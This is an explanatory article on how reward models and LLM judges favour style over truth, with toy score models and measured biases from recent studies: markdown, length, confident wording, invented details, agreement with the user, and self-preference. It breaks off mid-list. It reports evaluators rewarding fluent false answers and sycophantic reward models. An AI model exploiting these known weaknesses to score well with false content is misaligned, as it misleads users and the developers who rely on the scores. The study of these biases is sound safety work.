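# Bias in learned evaluators and how it adds to hallucination

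## What is a learned evaluator, and when is its signal biased?

A learned evaluator is a trained model that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. Developers use learned evaluators because most requests to a language model, such as explaining inflation, have no answer key, and paying people to read every answer is slow and expensive. One widely used kind, the reward model, learns from human comparisons of answers to give each answer a single score. Another, the LLM judge, is a large language model (LLM) with written instructions to grade an answer or choose between answers. Both can respond to how an answer is written as well as to whether it is true, so a false answer in a favoured style can get a high rating. A developer who relies on these ratings may end up with a model that produces more false answers.

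### Reward models

The raw material of a reward model is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the one that an annotator preferred. In the standard recipe that Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number, r. They then fit these numbers to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

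P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose answer A gets a score of 3 and answer B gets 2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73 times in 100. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

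The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73% as scores of 3 and 2, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. The label also records which answer won but not why. An annotator may have picked A because it was right, or because it was longer and sounded confident, and the loss is the same either way. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same preference data and that more data does not fix this, so an irrelevant feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one.

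Training evaluators on correctness labels would avoid part of the problem. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn from answers marked right or wrong to predict whether an answer is correct. They need a verifier or a known solution, so they are used mostly in mathematics and similar fields. Evaluators for open-ended questions are usually trained on preferences.

### LLM judges

A judge needs a prompt but no special training, although some developers train models for the job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats: scoring a single answer, choosing between two answers, and scoring an answer against a reference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds a fourth, ranking a whole list of answers. In principle, the reference matters a lot for factual questions, because a judge without one can rely only on its training.

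The wording of the prompt determines what "better" means. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early and widely copied chat benchmark. It lists six criteria (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail) and includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. Accuracy is one of the six, and depth and level of detail are hard to achieve in a short answer. A judge could follow these instructions exactly and still favour a detailed false answer over a short true one.

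Prompted judges and reward models are not entirely separate kinds of evaluator. Developers now often have a judge write the preference labels used to train a reward model, so the reward model can learn the judge's biases. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, treat the two as one family, calling prompted judges "generative" and reward models "discriminative".

### What people do with the scores

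The first use is ranking models. Several models answer the same prompts, an evaluator scores the answers, and each model's average score sets its place on a leaderboard. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work roughly like this.

A second use is gating, where a system shows an answer to the user, or adds it to a training set, only if the answer's score clears a threshold. A gate's sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of false answers it rejects. If a gate with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60% receives 100 correct and 100 false answers, it accepts 90 correct answers and 40 false ones, so almost a third of the accepted answers are false.

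In best-of-N selection, a model drafts N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Training changes the model itself. The model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a frozen copy of the original. The model being selected from or trained is called the policy. Optimisation pressure is how strongly selection or training pushes the policy towards high scores. It is slight when N is 2 and much heavier when N is 1,000 or training runs for thousands of updates. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) also lists data filtering and automated red-teaming (the machine search for prompts that make a model misbehave) as uses of reward models, so a flaw in one reward model can turn up in several places.

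### A toy score

An evaluator has signal bias when its score systematically depends on features that are irrelevant to the quality its users want it to measure. These are mostly surface features, which are properties of an answer's form such as length, markdown, tone or expressed confidence. Hedging, or wording that expresses uncertainty about a claim, is also a surface feature when it doesn't reflect real uncertainty.

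In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) suggest that annotators may prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. Asked for the capital of Australia, one model answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city", and another answers "Canberra". Annotators may prefer the first. The example is only an illustration, and any current judge would very probably get this question right, but it represents questions where the error is less well known.

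A toy score shows what has to happen for Sydney to win:

score = a × correctness + b × style + noise

Let correctness be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Let style run from 0 to 3, with one point each for a full sentence, an assured tone and an added detail. Set a = 2 and b = 1, so that a single point of style is worth half as much as being right. Without the noise, the scores are these:

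| Answer | Correctness | Style | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare "Canberra" | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fluent "Sydney" | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Fluent "Canberra" | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bare "Sydney" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fluent false answer scores one point higher than the bare true one, although no single feature of style outweighs truth. In general, a false answer wins whenever b times its lead in style exceeds a. Halving b to 0.5 lowers Sydney's score to 1.5, below that of the bare Canberra, so the evaluator ranks the true answer higher even though it is still biased.

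Such an evaluator can look good on average. Suppose there are 100 pairs of one true and one false answer. The answers match in style in 80 pairs, style favours the true answer in 10, and it favours the false one by the full three points in the other 10. The toy evaluator ranks 90 pairs correctly, and in the remaining 10 it prefers the false answer because it is better written.

Researchers find b in a real evaluator by making controlled edits, which change one property of an answer and keep the rest fixed. Rewriting the bare Canberra answer as the fluent one raises the score from 2 to 5 without changing correctness. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an unbiased judge as one that gives the same expected score before and after any edit that preserves an answer's facts and logic. Some of the paper's edits fully preserve both, such as putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:"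 in front of an otherwise identical answer. Another has a model insert a plausible academic citation to make the answer seem more authoritative, but this also adds a falsehood unless the reference exists and supports the claim.

Lamparth and colleagues use a formal model related to the toy score, in which a reward is a weighted sum of features plus a remainder. They estimate the weights on an audit set, the fixed collection of answers on which an evaluator is tested. The weights depend on the reward, the features and the audit set, so an evaluator with a small b on one collection of answers can have a larger b on another, including the answers that a policy produces after training.

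### Errors that are not signal bias

Averaging shrinks random error, the noise term. Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1. With b = 0.5, the bare Canberra deserves to win and does so on average, but chance still puts Sydney ahead in about 36% of single comparisons. Averaging 25 scores for each answer cuts that to about 4%. With b = 1, averaging makes the outcome worse, because Sydney wins 76% of single comparisons and practically all of the averaged ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, observed something similar in practice when he had 12 judges mark 2,377 student essays, with at least three calls per essay. Repetition made a judge's marks consistent, but on four of the five essay collections they stayed further from the human reference than a second trained human's marks did, or failed to reach the required accuracy.

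Adding more judges helps only where their errors differ, because a majority vote keeps the biases they share. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models each judge's score as a mixture of true quality and hidden factors common to several judges, such as a bias toward long answers.

General leniency is a constant added to every score. It cancels when the same evaluator compares answers, as the Bradley-Terry formula shows, but it matters a great deal for a gate, which accepts or rejects each answer by a score threshold. Sunkavalli's judges all correlated about equally well with human marks (between .47 and .56), yet the harshest and the most generous were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave the top mark of 5 to more than half of the unaltered answers. Such leniency raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and moving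 the threshold can offset it. That doesn't help in the Canberra example, because any threshold low enough to admit the bare true answer, which scored 2, also admits the fluent false one, which scored 3.

A judge can also be wrong through ignorance. Zhou and colleagues distinguish judgment error from judgment bias, and one of their examples of error is a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it does not detect the mistake. It would make this error whatever the style of the answer. The distinction seems right, but the two failures reinforce each other. In the toy score, a is close to zero for a question the judge cannot answer, so any positive b decides the outcome.

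Bias is hardest to distinguish from a justified preference for readable text. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, argue that bias has meaning only relative to a stated goal or reference. If the goal is truth alone, the right value of b is zero. For a tutoring service, clear sentences are part of the quality, so the right b is above zero and only the excess is bias. Fein and colleagues take a similar position on length. They ask a reward model to be neutral about length only between equally correct answers, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead. By that standard, clarity may reasonably break a tie between two true answers to a factual question if readability is a stated goal, but it should not make up for a false claim.

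Some features are hard to classify as spurious or informative. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true quality does not depend on it when the prompt and all other features are held fixed. Length often does not meet this definition, because longer answers tend to contain more of what the user needed. Some of the added length is still padding, and preference data alone cannot separate it from the informative part.

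### Names for the problem

"Signal bias" is not a settled term. Researchers working on reward models usually refer to "spurious correlations", as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) does, or to "reward-model bias". Those working on LLM judges use "judge bias", "judgment bias" and "scoring bias", while statisticians use "confounders". Researchers in educational measurement, who have studied human examiners for a century, use "rater effects". *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adopts their view that a rating is a noisy measurement of a hidden quality, shaped by the rater's habits.

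These names do not all mean the same thing. *CyclicJudge* (2026), for example, defines judge bias as each judge's constant offset from the average of its panel. This offset measures leniency, but it misses any preference the whole panel shares, because that preference is already part of the average. A method that removes judge bias in this sense may therefore leave the preference for a fluent answer of "Sydney" unchanged.

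### Hallucination and partial validation

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how the word first meant text that strays from a given input and later widened to untrue text in general. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) therefore distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge or cannot be verified, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the material or instructions supplied. The Sydney answer is a factuality hallucination. A summary that adds a sales figure missing from the original document is a faithfulness hallucination, even if the figure is correct. Usage varies, however. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, counts a misread question as a faithfulness hallucination, so two published hallucination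 rates may not cover the same errors.

*HalluScore* also has a category for answers whose main point is right but whose added details are wrong. These matter for evaluators because a single score covers the whole answer. Partial validation means approving a whole answer because of its good parts or its form, even though some of its claims are false. It resembles what examiners call halo, where a general impression affects the marks for separate qualities. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that his judges show more halo than trained human markers, who also show it.

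Suppose a fluent answer makes four claims: Canberra is the capital of Australia, it lies inland between Sydney and Melbourne, Parliament moved there in 1927, and it replaced Sydney as the seat of government. The last claim is false because the earlier seat was Melbourne. If correctness is the share of true claims, the toy score for this answer is 2 × 0.75 + 3 = 4.5. A fully accurate version in the same style gets 5, but with the same noise as before, the flawed version scores higher in about 36% of single comparisons. The one-word answer "Canberra" contains nothing false and still gets 2.

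## Which styles do evaluators favour, and how strongly?

The toy score arbitrarily gave each point of style half the weight of being right. In tests of real evaluators, markdown and length have large effects on many of them, and agreement with the user has a large effect on some reward models. Invented citations rarely affect the stronger judges' decisions. The sizes of these effects vary widely between evaluators, and the direction of the length effect also varies.

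Researchers began cataloguing these preferences soon after LLM judges came into use. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts that Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that LLM judges agreed closely with human raters but favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own answers. Koo, Chen, Ye and their colleagues had extended the list by the end of 2024. Most of the names still in use come from these studies, but the studies measured old models. The newest judge named below is GPT-5, from August 2025, so even the recent figures may not hold for judges used in late 2026.

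### Markdown or plain prose

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested whether a judge prefers markdown when the content stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers to 50 questions in two versions, one with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and one in plain prose. Five judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either version or declare a tie. The style bias is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge that picks markdown 80% of the time, prose 10% and a tie 10% has a bias of +0.70.

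| Judge | All questions | Factual | Maths | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.80 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.15 | −0.45 |

Every judge preferred markdown on factual questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it every time. GPT-4o's average preference was small, but it moderately preferred markdown on factual questions and preferred prose just as strongly in creative writing. Each topic has only ten questions, so the individual figures are rough, but all five judges favoured markdown less in creative writing than on factual questions.

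To check whether markdown is easier to read, which would justify the judges' preference, Soumik had two people, one of them himself, read 30 of the pairs and say which version they would rather use. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, an average of 57%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3-70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, so the human choices were close to chance.

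This check has only 60 verdicts, half of them from someone who knew the hypothesis. Soumik discarded a third annotator, who had picked the first answer every time, and estimates the margin of error at about 13 points. If the true human rate were 70%, the top of that range, both Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 would still be well above it, but Llama 3.3-70B would not. Llama also looks more biased on these 30 pairs than on the full set, where its score was only +0.40. The evidence of bias is therefore fairly good for the Gemini models and Claude, and weaker for Llama.

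Both versions have the same content, so the preference only decides between answers that should have tied. A different test is needed to show whether markdown can also lead an evaluator to prefer a worse answer over a better one.

### Style against quality

Zhou and colleagues built that test, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers that human annotators had already compared. For most features, Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers dropped any pair in which the better answer no longer won. That left between 291 and 500 pairs for each of 12 biases.

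Their measure, the Bias Sensitivity Rate, is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that the edit overturns:

Bias Sensitivity Rate = verdicts correct before the edit and wrong after it / verdicts correct before the edit

A judge's verdict counts as correct if it agrees with the human annotators. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and 16 of those 80 verdicts flip when markdown is added to the worse answers, its rate for formatting is 20%. The worse answer need not be false, so the rate measures how often style outweighs overall quality, which includes more than truth.

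Zhou and colleagues tested 18 evaluators. Seven were general-purpose models used as judges (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Kimi K2, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), four were trained for judging (JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and Selene), and seven were reward models. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for six of them. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B are reward models that Fein and colleagues also tested. Dashes mark edits that concern a comparison and so do not apply to reward models.

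| Feature added or changed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o4-mini | Prometheus 7B | Skywork-Llama-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0 | 11.2 | 30.5 | 51.2 | 15.5 | 38.2 |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1 | 22.1 | 13.7 | 53.2 | 20.4 | 35.2 |
| Citations and authorities | 28.2 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 62.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Confident wording | 35.3 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 68.4 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
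| Agreement or flattery | 39.7 | 8.1 | 14.8 | 45.4 | 13.7 | 19.8 |
| Emotional tone | 22.3 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 51.4 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Specific details | 45.5 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 68.6 | 7.9 | 18.9 |
| Claimed majority opinion | 43.6 | 19.5 | 8.8 | 25.2 | – | – |
| "Wait" between the answers | 13.5 | 11.9 | 8.5 | 15.2 | – | – |
| Position | 52.8 | 9.6 | 9.1 | 30.8 | – | – |
| Gender cue | 16.3 | 10.3 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 15.2 | 32.5 |
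| Race cue | 21.7 | 12.7 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 21.1 | 39.3 |
| Overall | 35.2 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 42.4 | 11.4 | 23.3 |

Formatting can overturn correct verdicts as well as break ties. It overturned about a fifth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, that judge's highest rate for any of the 12 edits. The share was similar for Skywork-Llama-8B and over a third for AllenAI-Llama-8B. These two reward models were almost equally accurate before the edits (83.0% and 83.1%), but AllenAI-Llama-8B's overall rate was twice Skywork-Llama-8B's, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to how easily style misleads an evaluator.

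The models trained to judge had overall rates between 24% and 42%, compared with 10% to 12% for the four strongest general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training a model to judge may teach it to rely on superficial cues. Size could explain some of the gap, because these specialised judges have only 7 to 13 billion parameters. The small general-purpose models Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had rates of 22% and 27%, close to that of Selene, the best of the specialised judges.

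The rates also make the strong judges look worse than they are, because they include only flips from correct to wrong. Across all the edits, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts but corrected 291 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, compared with a sensitivity rate of 10%. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1,087 and corrected 118, a fall of more than 21 points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the losses (288) and corrections (243) were close enough that the difference could be chance. If the edits only pulled judges towards the worse answer, there would be almost no corrections, so many of the strong judges' flips probably involved verdicts that were likely to flip under any change.

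In the identity rows, the better answer opens with a phrase such as "I am a woman" or "I am black", while the worse answer is unchanged. These rows need separate caution because a preference against the better answer may be prejudice, or it may be a reasonable response to a remark that is irrelevant and, coming from an AI system, untrue.

### The order of the answers

Position bias was one of the main worries in the early catalogues. Soumik tested for it by showing five judges two identical answers and counting how often they chose the first. The bias was at most 0.04 in every judge.

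Position bias has not disappeared everywhere. In JudgeBiasBench, swapping the order of two unequal answers overturned 25.4% of Kimi K2's correct verdicts and 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's. Soumik's test used different models and identical texts, which a judge can safely call a tie. His data on real answer pairs also suggest that order affects close calls. He asked for each verdict twice, with the answers swapped, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. The share of ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. Some of those reversals are random variation between calls, but a judge that doesn't consistently favour either position can still be sensitive to order.

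Reward models also have a form of position bias, although they score each answer separately. Fein and colleagues varied the position of the correct option within multiple-choice questions. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, but the gap was zero on a broader set of reasoning tasks.

### Length

Fein and colleagues found that an old reward model favoured long answers, as evaluators are usually assumed to do, but that newer ones could be biased towards short answers.

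They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems with known solutions. For each problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a wrong solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model unaffected by length should rank the correct solution above the wrong one equally often with and without padding. The table shows how often each reward model ranked the correct solution higher, in per cent.

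| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |

When the solutions had similar lengths, DeBERTa's accuracy was close to chance. With padding, it rose to 84%, but only because the longer solution was the correct one. In terms of the toy score, *a* was near zero and length decided the outcome.

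The four newer models ranked the correct solution lower when it was padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B ranked a concise wrong solution above the correct one in 19% of comparisons when the correct one was also concise, and in 44% when it was padded. Developers had curated these models' training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected. This penalty can let concise false answers win. Part of it may be deserved, though, because a fairly small model wrote the padding and may have added clumsy or mistaken steps to some solutions.

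Other measurements suggest that even the same reward models can favour longer answers. On RewardBench2, a benchmark of varied requests, Fein and colleagues found that the newer models' scores still rose with length. The rank correlations were 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. AllenAI-Llama-8B, which penalised padding the most in maths, lost 38.2% of its correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench when the worse answer was longer.

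These results can be roughly reconciled. Padding adds nothing to a complete maths solution, whereas extra length adds something useful to many open-ended answers. The RewardBench2 figures also pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers than others. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 candidate answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation across the five models was only 0.10. In JudgeBiasBench, the rewriting also shortens the better answer, which may remove useful content. A claim that an evaluator favours long answers therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the kind of extra text.

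LLM judges also differ in how much they favour length. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. In about a third of the pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original, so he scored each verdict by actual length. The preference for the longer version was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. With 50 pairs, −0.12 is a net difference of six verdicts, so Claude's preference may not be real.

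Soumik also cut 25 long answers from about 485 words each to about 182, removing real content. All five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. They could all recognise a fuller answer, but the Gemini and Llama judges also gave credit for filler.

### Citations, details and popular opinion

To illustrate how an invented citation can sway an evaluator, Zhou and colleagues give an answer that cites volume 4 of a "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy" to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

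Adding citations and appeals to authority to the worse answer overturned 3.1% of correct verdicts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.6% for o4-mini, 5.8% for Kimi K2 and 10.6% for DeepSeek-R1. The better reward models were about as resistant. Among models trained for judging, the rate was 42.4% for Auto-J and 62.5% for Prometheus. The early view that learned evaluators are easily swayed by references therefore fits some specialised judges much better than the strong general-purpose models.

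Evaluators differ even more in how they respond to specific details. Adding precise numbers or technical terms to the worse answer overturned fewer than 2% of the correct verdicts of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, but 68.6% for Prometheus and 75.1% for Auto-J. Reward models fell in between, with 7.9% for Skywork-Llama-8B, 18.9% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 38.2% for a related AllenAI model built on the base version of Llama. This matters for hallucination because false statements often include exact dates and figures. A weak evaluator may score an answer with an invented number above a vaguer answer that is true.

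Claims about popular opinion swayed some strong judges more than citations did. When the prompt said that most people preferred the worse answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 19.5% of its correct verdicts and Kimi K2 lost 22.6%. However, the claim was in the judge's instructions, where a model writing an answer could not normally put it, so it is more of a danger for careless evaluation set-ups than for training.

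### Agreement with the user

Researchers usually call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tested a simple form of it on multiple-choice questions from four collections. For each reward model, they kept only the questions where it scored the correct option highest. They then added the user's guess to the question ("I think the answer is ...") and had the model score the options again. Since the model had started with the right answer, any switch to the user's wrong answer lowered its accuracy.

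Of the five evaluators, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the wrong suggestion least often, at 24% of the time. The rate was 31% for Skywork-Llama-8B, 43% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 58% for AllenAI-Llama-8B and 63% for DeBERTa.

DeBERTa's figure probably reflects general instability more than deference to the user. When the user suggested the correct answer, DeBERTa favoured it only 60% of the time, even though it had ranked the same answer first without any suggestion. AllenAI-Llama-8B, by contrast, agreed with correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, so the user's opinion strongly influenced it, which helped or hurt depending on whether the user was right.

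The effect also depended on the subject. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted 76% of wrong suggestions in maths but 27% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. The figures for Skywork-Llama-8B were 51% and 12%. The candidate answers in maths contained no working, which perhaps made them harder for the reward models to judge and gave the user's guess more weight.

JudgeBiasBench reports lower numbers for the same two models, 19.8% and 13.7%, and between 8% and 15% for the strongest general-purpose judges. It edits the worse answer to agree with the user or flatter them, but keeps the rest of the answer. In the test by Fein and colleagues, the answer is little more than the option the user named. That design isolates the effect of agreement well, but it probably exaggerates how often agreement would decide between two full answers.

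### The judge's own answers

A judge may also favour text it wrote. In a September 2026 test reported in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered specialist medical questions and also judged the answers. All eight favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

The comparison holds the answer fixed, so a model cannot get this advantage just by writing better answers than its rivals. The preference persisted with and without a grading rubric. Naming the author of each answer weakened the preference by only 0.094 places, so the judges were not simply rewarding their own name.

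A model may overrate its own answers because it makes the same mistakes when grading as when answering. If it has learned something false about a drug, it will repeat the error in its answer and then miss it when grading. It would overrate the same error in anyone's text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates this effect from self-preference by using stand-in models of matching ability as a baseline and counting only the excess as self-preference. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, this correction removed 98.76% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, seven of 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers, and the Qwen2.5 models had it consistently.

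Self-preference exists, but uncorrected measurements can greatly overstate it. The 1.22 places in the medical test may partly reflect shared mistakes of this sort, because the outside judges may not have the same gaps in their knowledge. Whether the cause is self-preference or a shared mistake matters little in practice to someone who uses a model to check its own work, because the false claim gets a good score either way.

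In *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, a GPT-5 judge did not appear to favour its own text. Models explained where an AI agent's multi-step work had first gone wrong, and both the judge and human annotators scored the explanations on a five-point scale. For GPT-5's own explanations, the judge's average differed from the human average by only 0.15 points, similar to the gaps for the other models.

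The AgentHallu test gave the judge little opportunity to favour its own answers, because it had a human-written explanation to compare each answer with and a fixed rubric that put accuracy first. The medical judges, by contrast, ranked answers to open questions. The GPT-5 judge also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro lower scores than the human annotators did, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Gemini's more complex writing. A judge can raise its own model's place on a leaderboard by underrating a rival as well as by overrating itself. The AgentHallu result is good evidence that self-preference can be small when a judge has a reliable reference, but it does not contradict the medical finding.

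Soumik tested judges on 50 pairs of answers, each with one from Gemini 2.5 Pro and one from Claude Sonnet 4, and found that the judges did not consistently prefer the answer from their own model family. The two models wrote their answers independently, so a preference for one could also reflect a real difference in quality.

### The style of particular models

Judges' preference for their own text may extend to text that resembles it. *Who Judges Matters* cites earlier findings that judges favour models that behave like them. In the paper's own design, no judge scores its own answers, so any remaining preference must be for related models. The paper also records the probability each judge assigns to an answer's wording, to test whether familiarity explains the preference.

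Fein and colleagues applied a similar idea to reward models. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and asked how typical each answer was of ten open language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The measure for a language model m is

style match = s(m) − median of s over the other nine models

where s is the log-probability that a model gives to the answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Common, predictable wording raises s for every model, and subtracting the median removes most of that shared part. What remains is high when the text is more typical of m than of the others. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the style match and the reward.

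The average strength of the correlation was modest, between 0.08 and 0.12 for the five reward models. Each reward model also had stronger correlations, positive or negative, with particular language models, between 0.2 and 0.4 in size. Squaring a correlation gives roughly the share of variation it accounts for, so model style is associated with about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 4% to 16% in the stronger cases. The newer reward models were no better than DeBERTa in this respect.

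This is weaker evidence of bias than the maths test of length, because Fein and colleagues did not hold answer quality fixed. If one language model tends to write better answers, text that resembles its output may deserve a higher reward. The method also requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, so the researchers could not apply it to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose answers appear in many preference datasets.

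## Why do evaluators learn these preferences?

A reward model's preference for style can come from the people or LLM judges who rated its training answers, from the mix of answers they compared, or from its base language model.

### Human raters

People can notice that an answer reads well more quickly than they can check its facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how this affects ratings. One group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 5, and a second group looked for ten kinds of error in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered the overall mark most. Factual errors lowered it much less, and they were the errors the crowdworkers agreed on least.

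The researchers then told the models to sound either authoritative or unsure, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Overall, the crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The crowdworkers reported more errors in unsure answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, apparently because the unsure answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall mark, but that proves little by itself, since good answers may sound more assertive. The error counts are better evidence, although the researchers knew the hypothesis when they checked the answers.

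Evidence is mixed on whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters are more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found no such preference. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, and three people compared the two versions in each of 100 pairs. People chose the sycophantic version only about half the time. The paper's example of that version effusively praises the user's "insightful question", so raters may have disliked the flattery but still been open to subtler agreement.

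### The preference data

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined length bias in three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers, and Stack uses upvotes on technical questions. RLCD is synthetic: a model was instructed to write good and bad answers, and the instruction determined each answer's label. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and measured the correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often, and trained again.

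| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Length–reward correlation | Correlation after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

WebGPT's labels favoured length the least, yet its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length. Singhal and colleagues explain this by examining individual training pairs, most of which left the reward model unsure. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where the raters preferred the shorter one. A preference for length was easy to learn, while the raters' other preferences were hard to learn. The WebGPT model ranked 61.5% of test pairs correctly, only about six points better than always choosing the longer answer. After the data was balanced for length, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance.

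These were small models from 2023, but length still matters in newer ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between length and reward for the reward model used in its experiments. Its control dataset of 1,000 preference pairs also shows how easily a stray cue can get into the data. The preferred answers were longer on average, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected answers contained one. A reward model could therefore rank many of the pairs correctly just by favoring exclamation marks.

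Other features show similar imbalances. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which was used to train the four reward models they tested. When only one answer contained a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was labelled the better one 54.4% of the time.

### Why more data may not help

Suppose that in every training pair the true answer also leads by one point of style, and that annotators choose it 88% of the time. Three different rewards fit these choices equally well:

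- 2 × correctness
- 2 × style
- correctness + style

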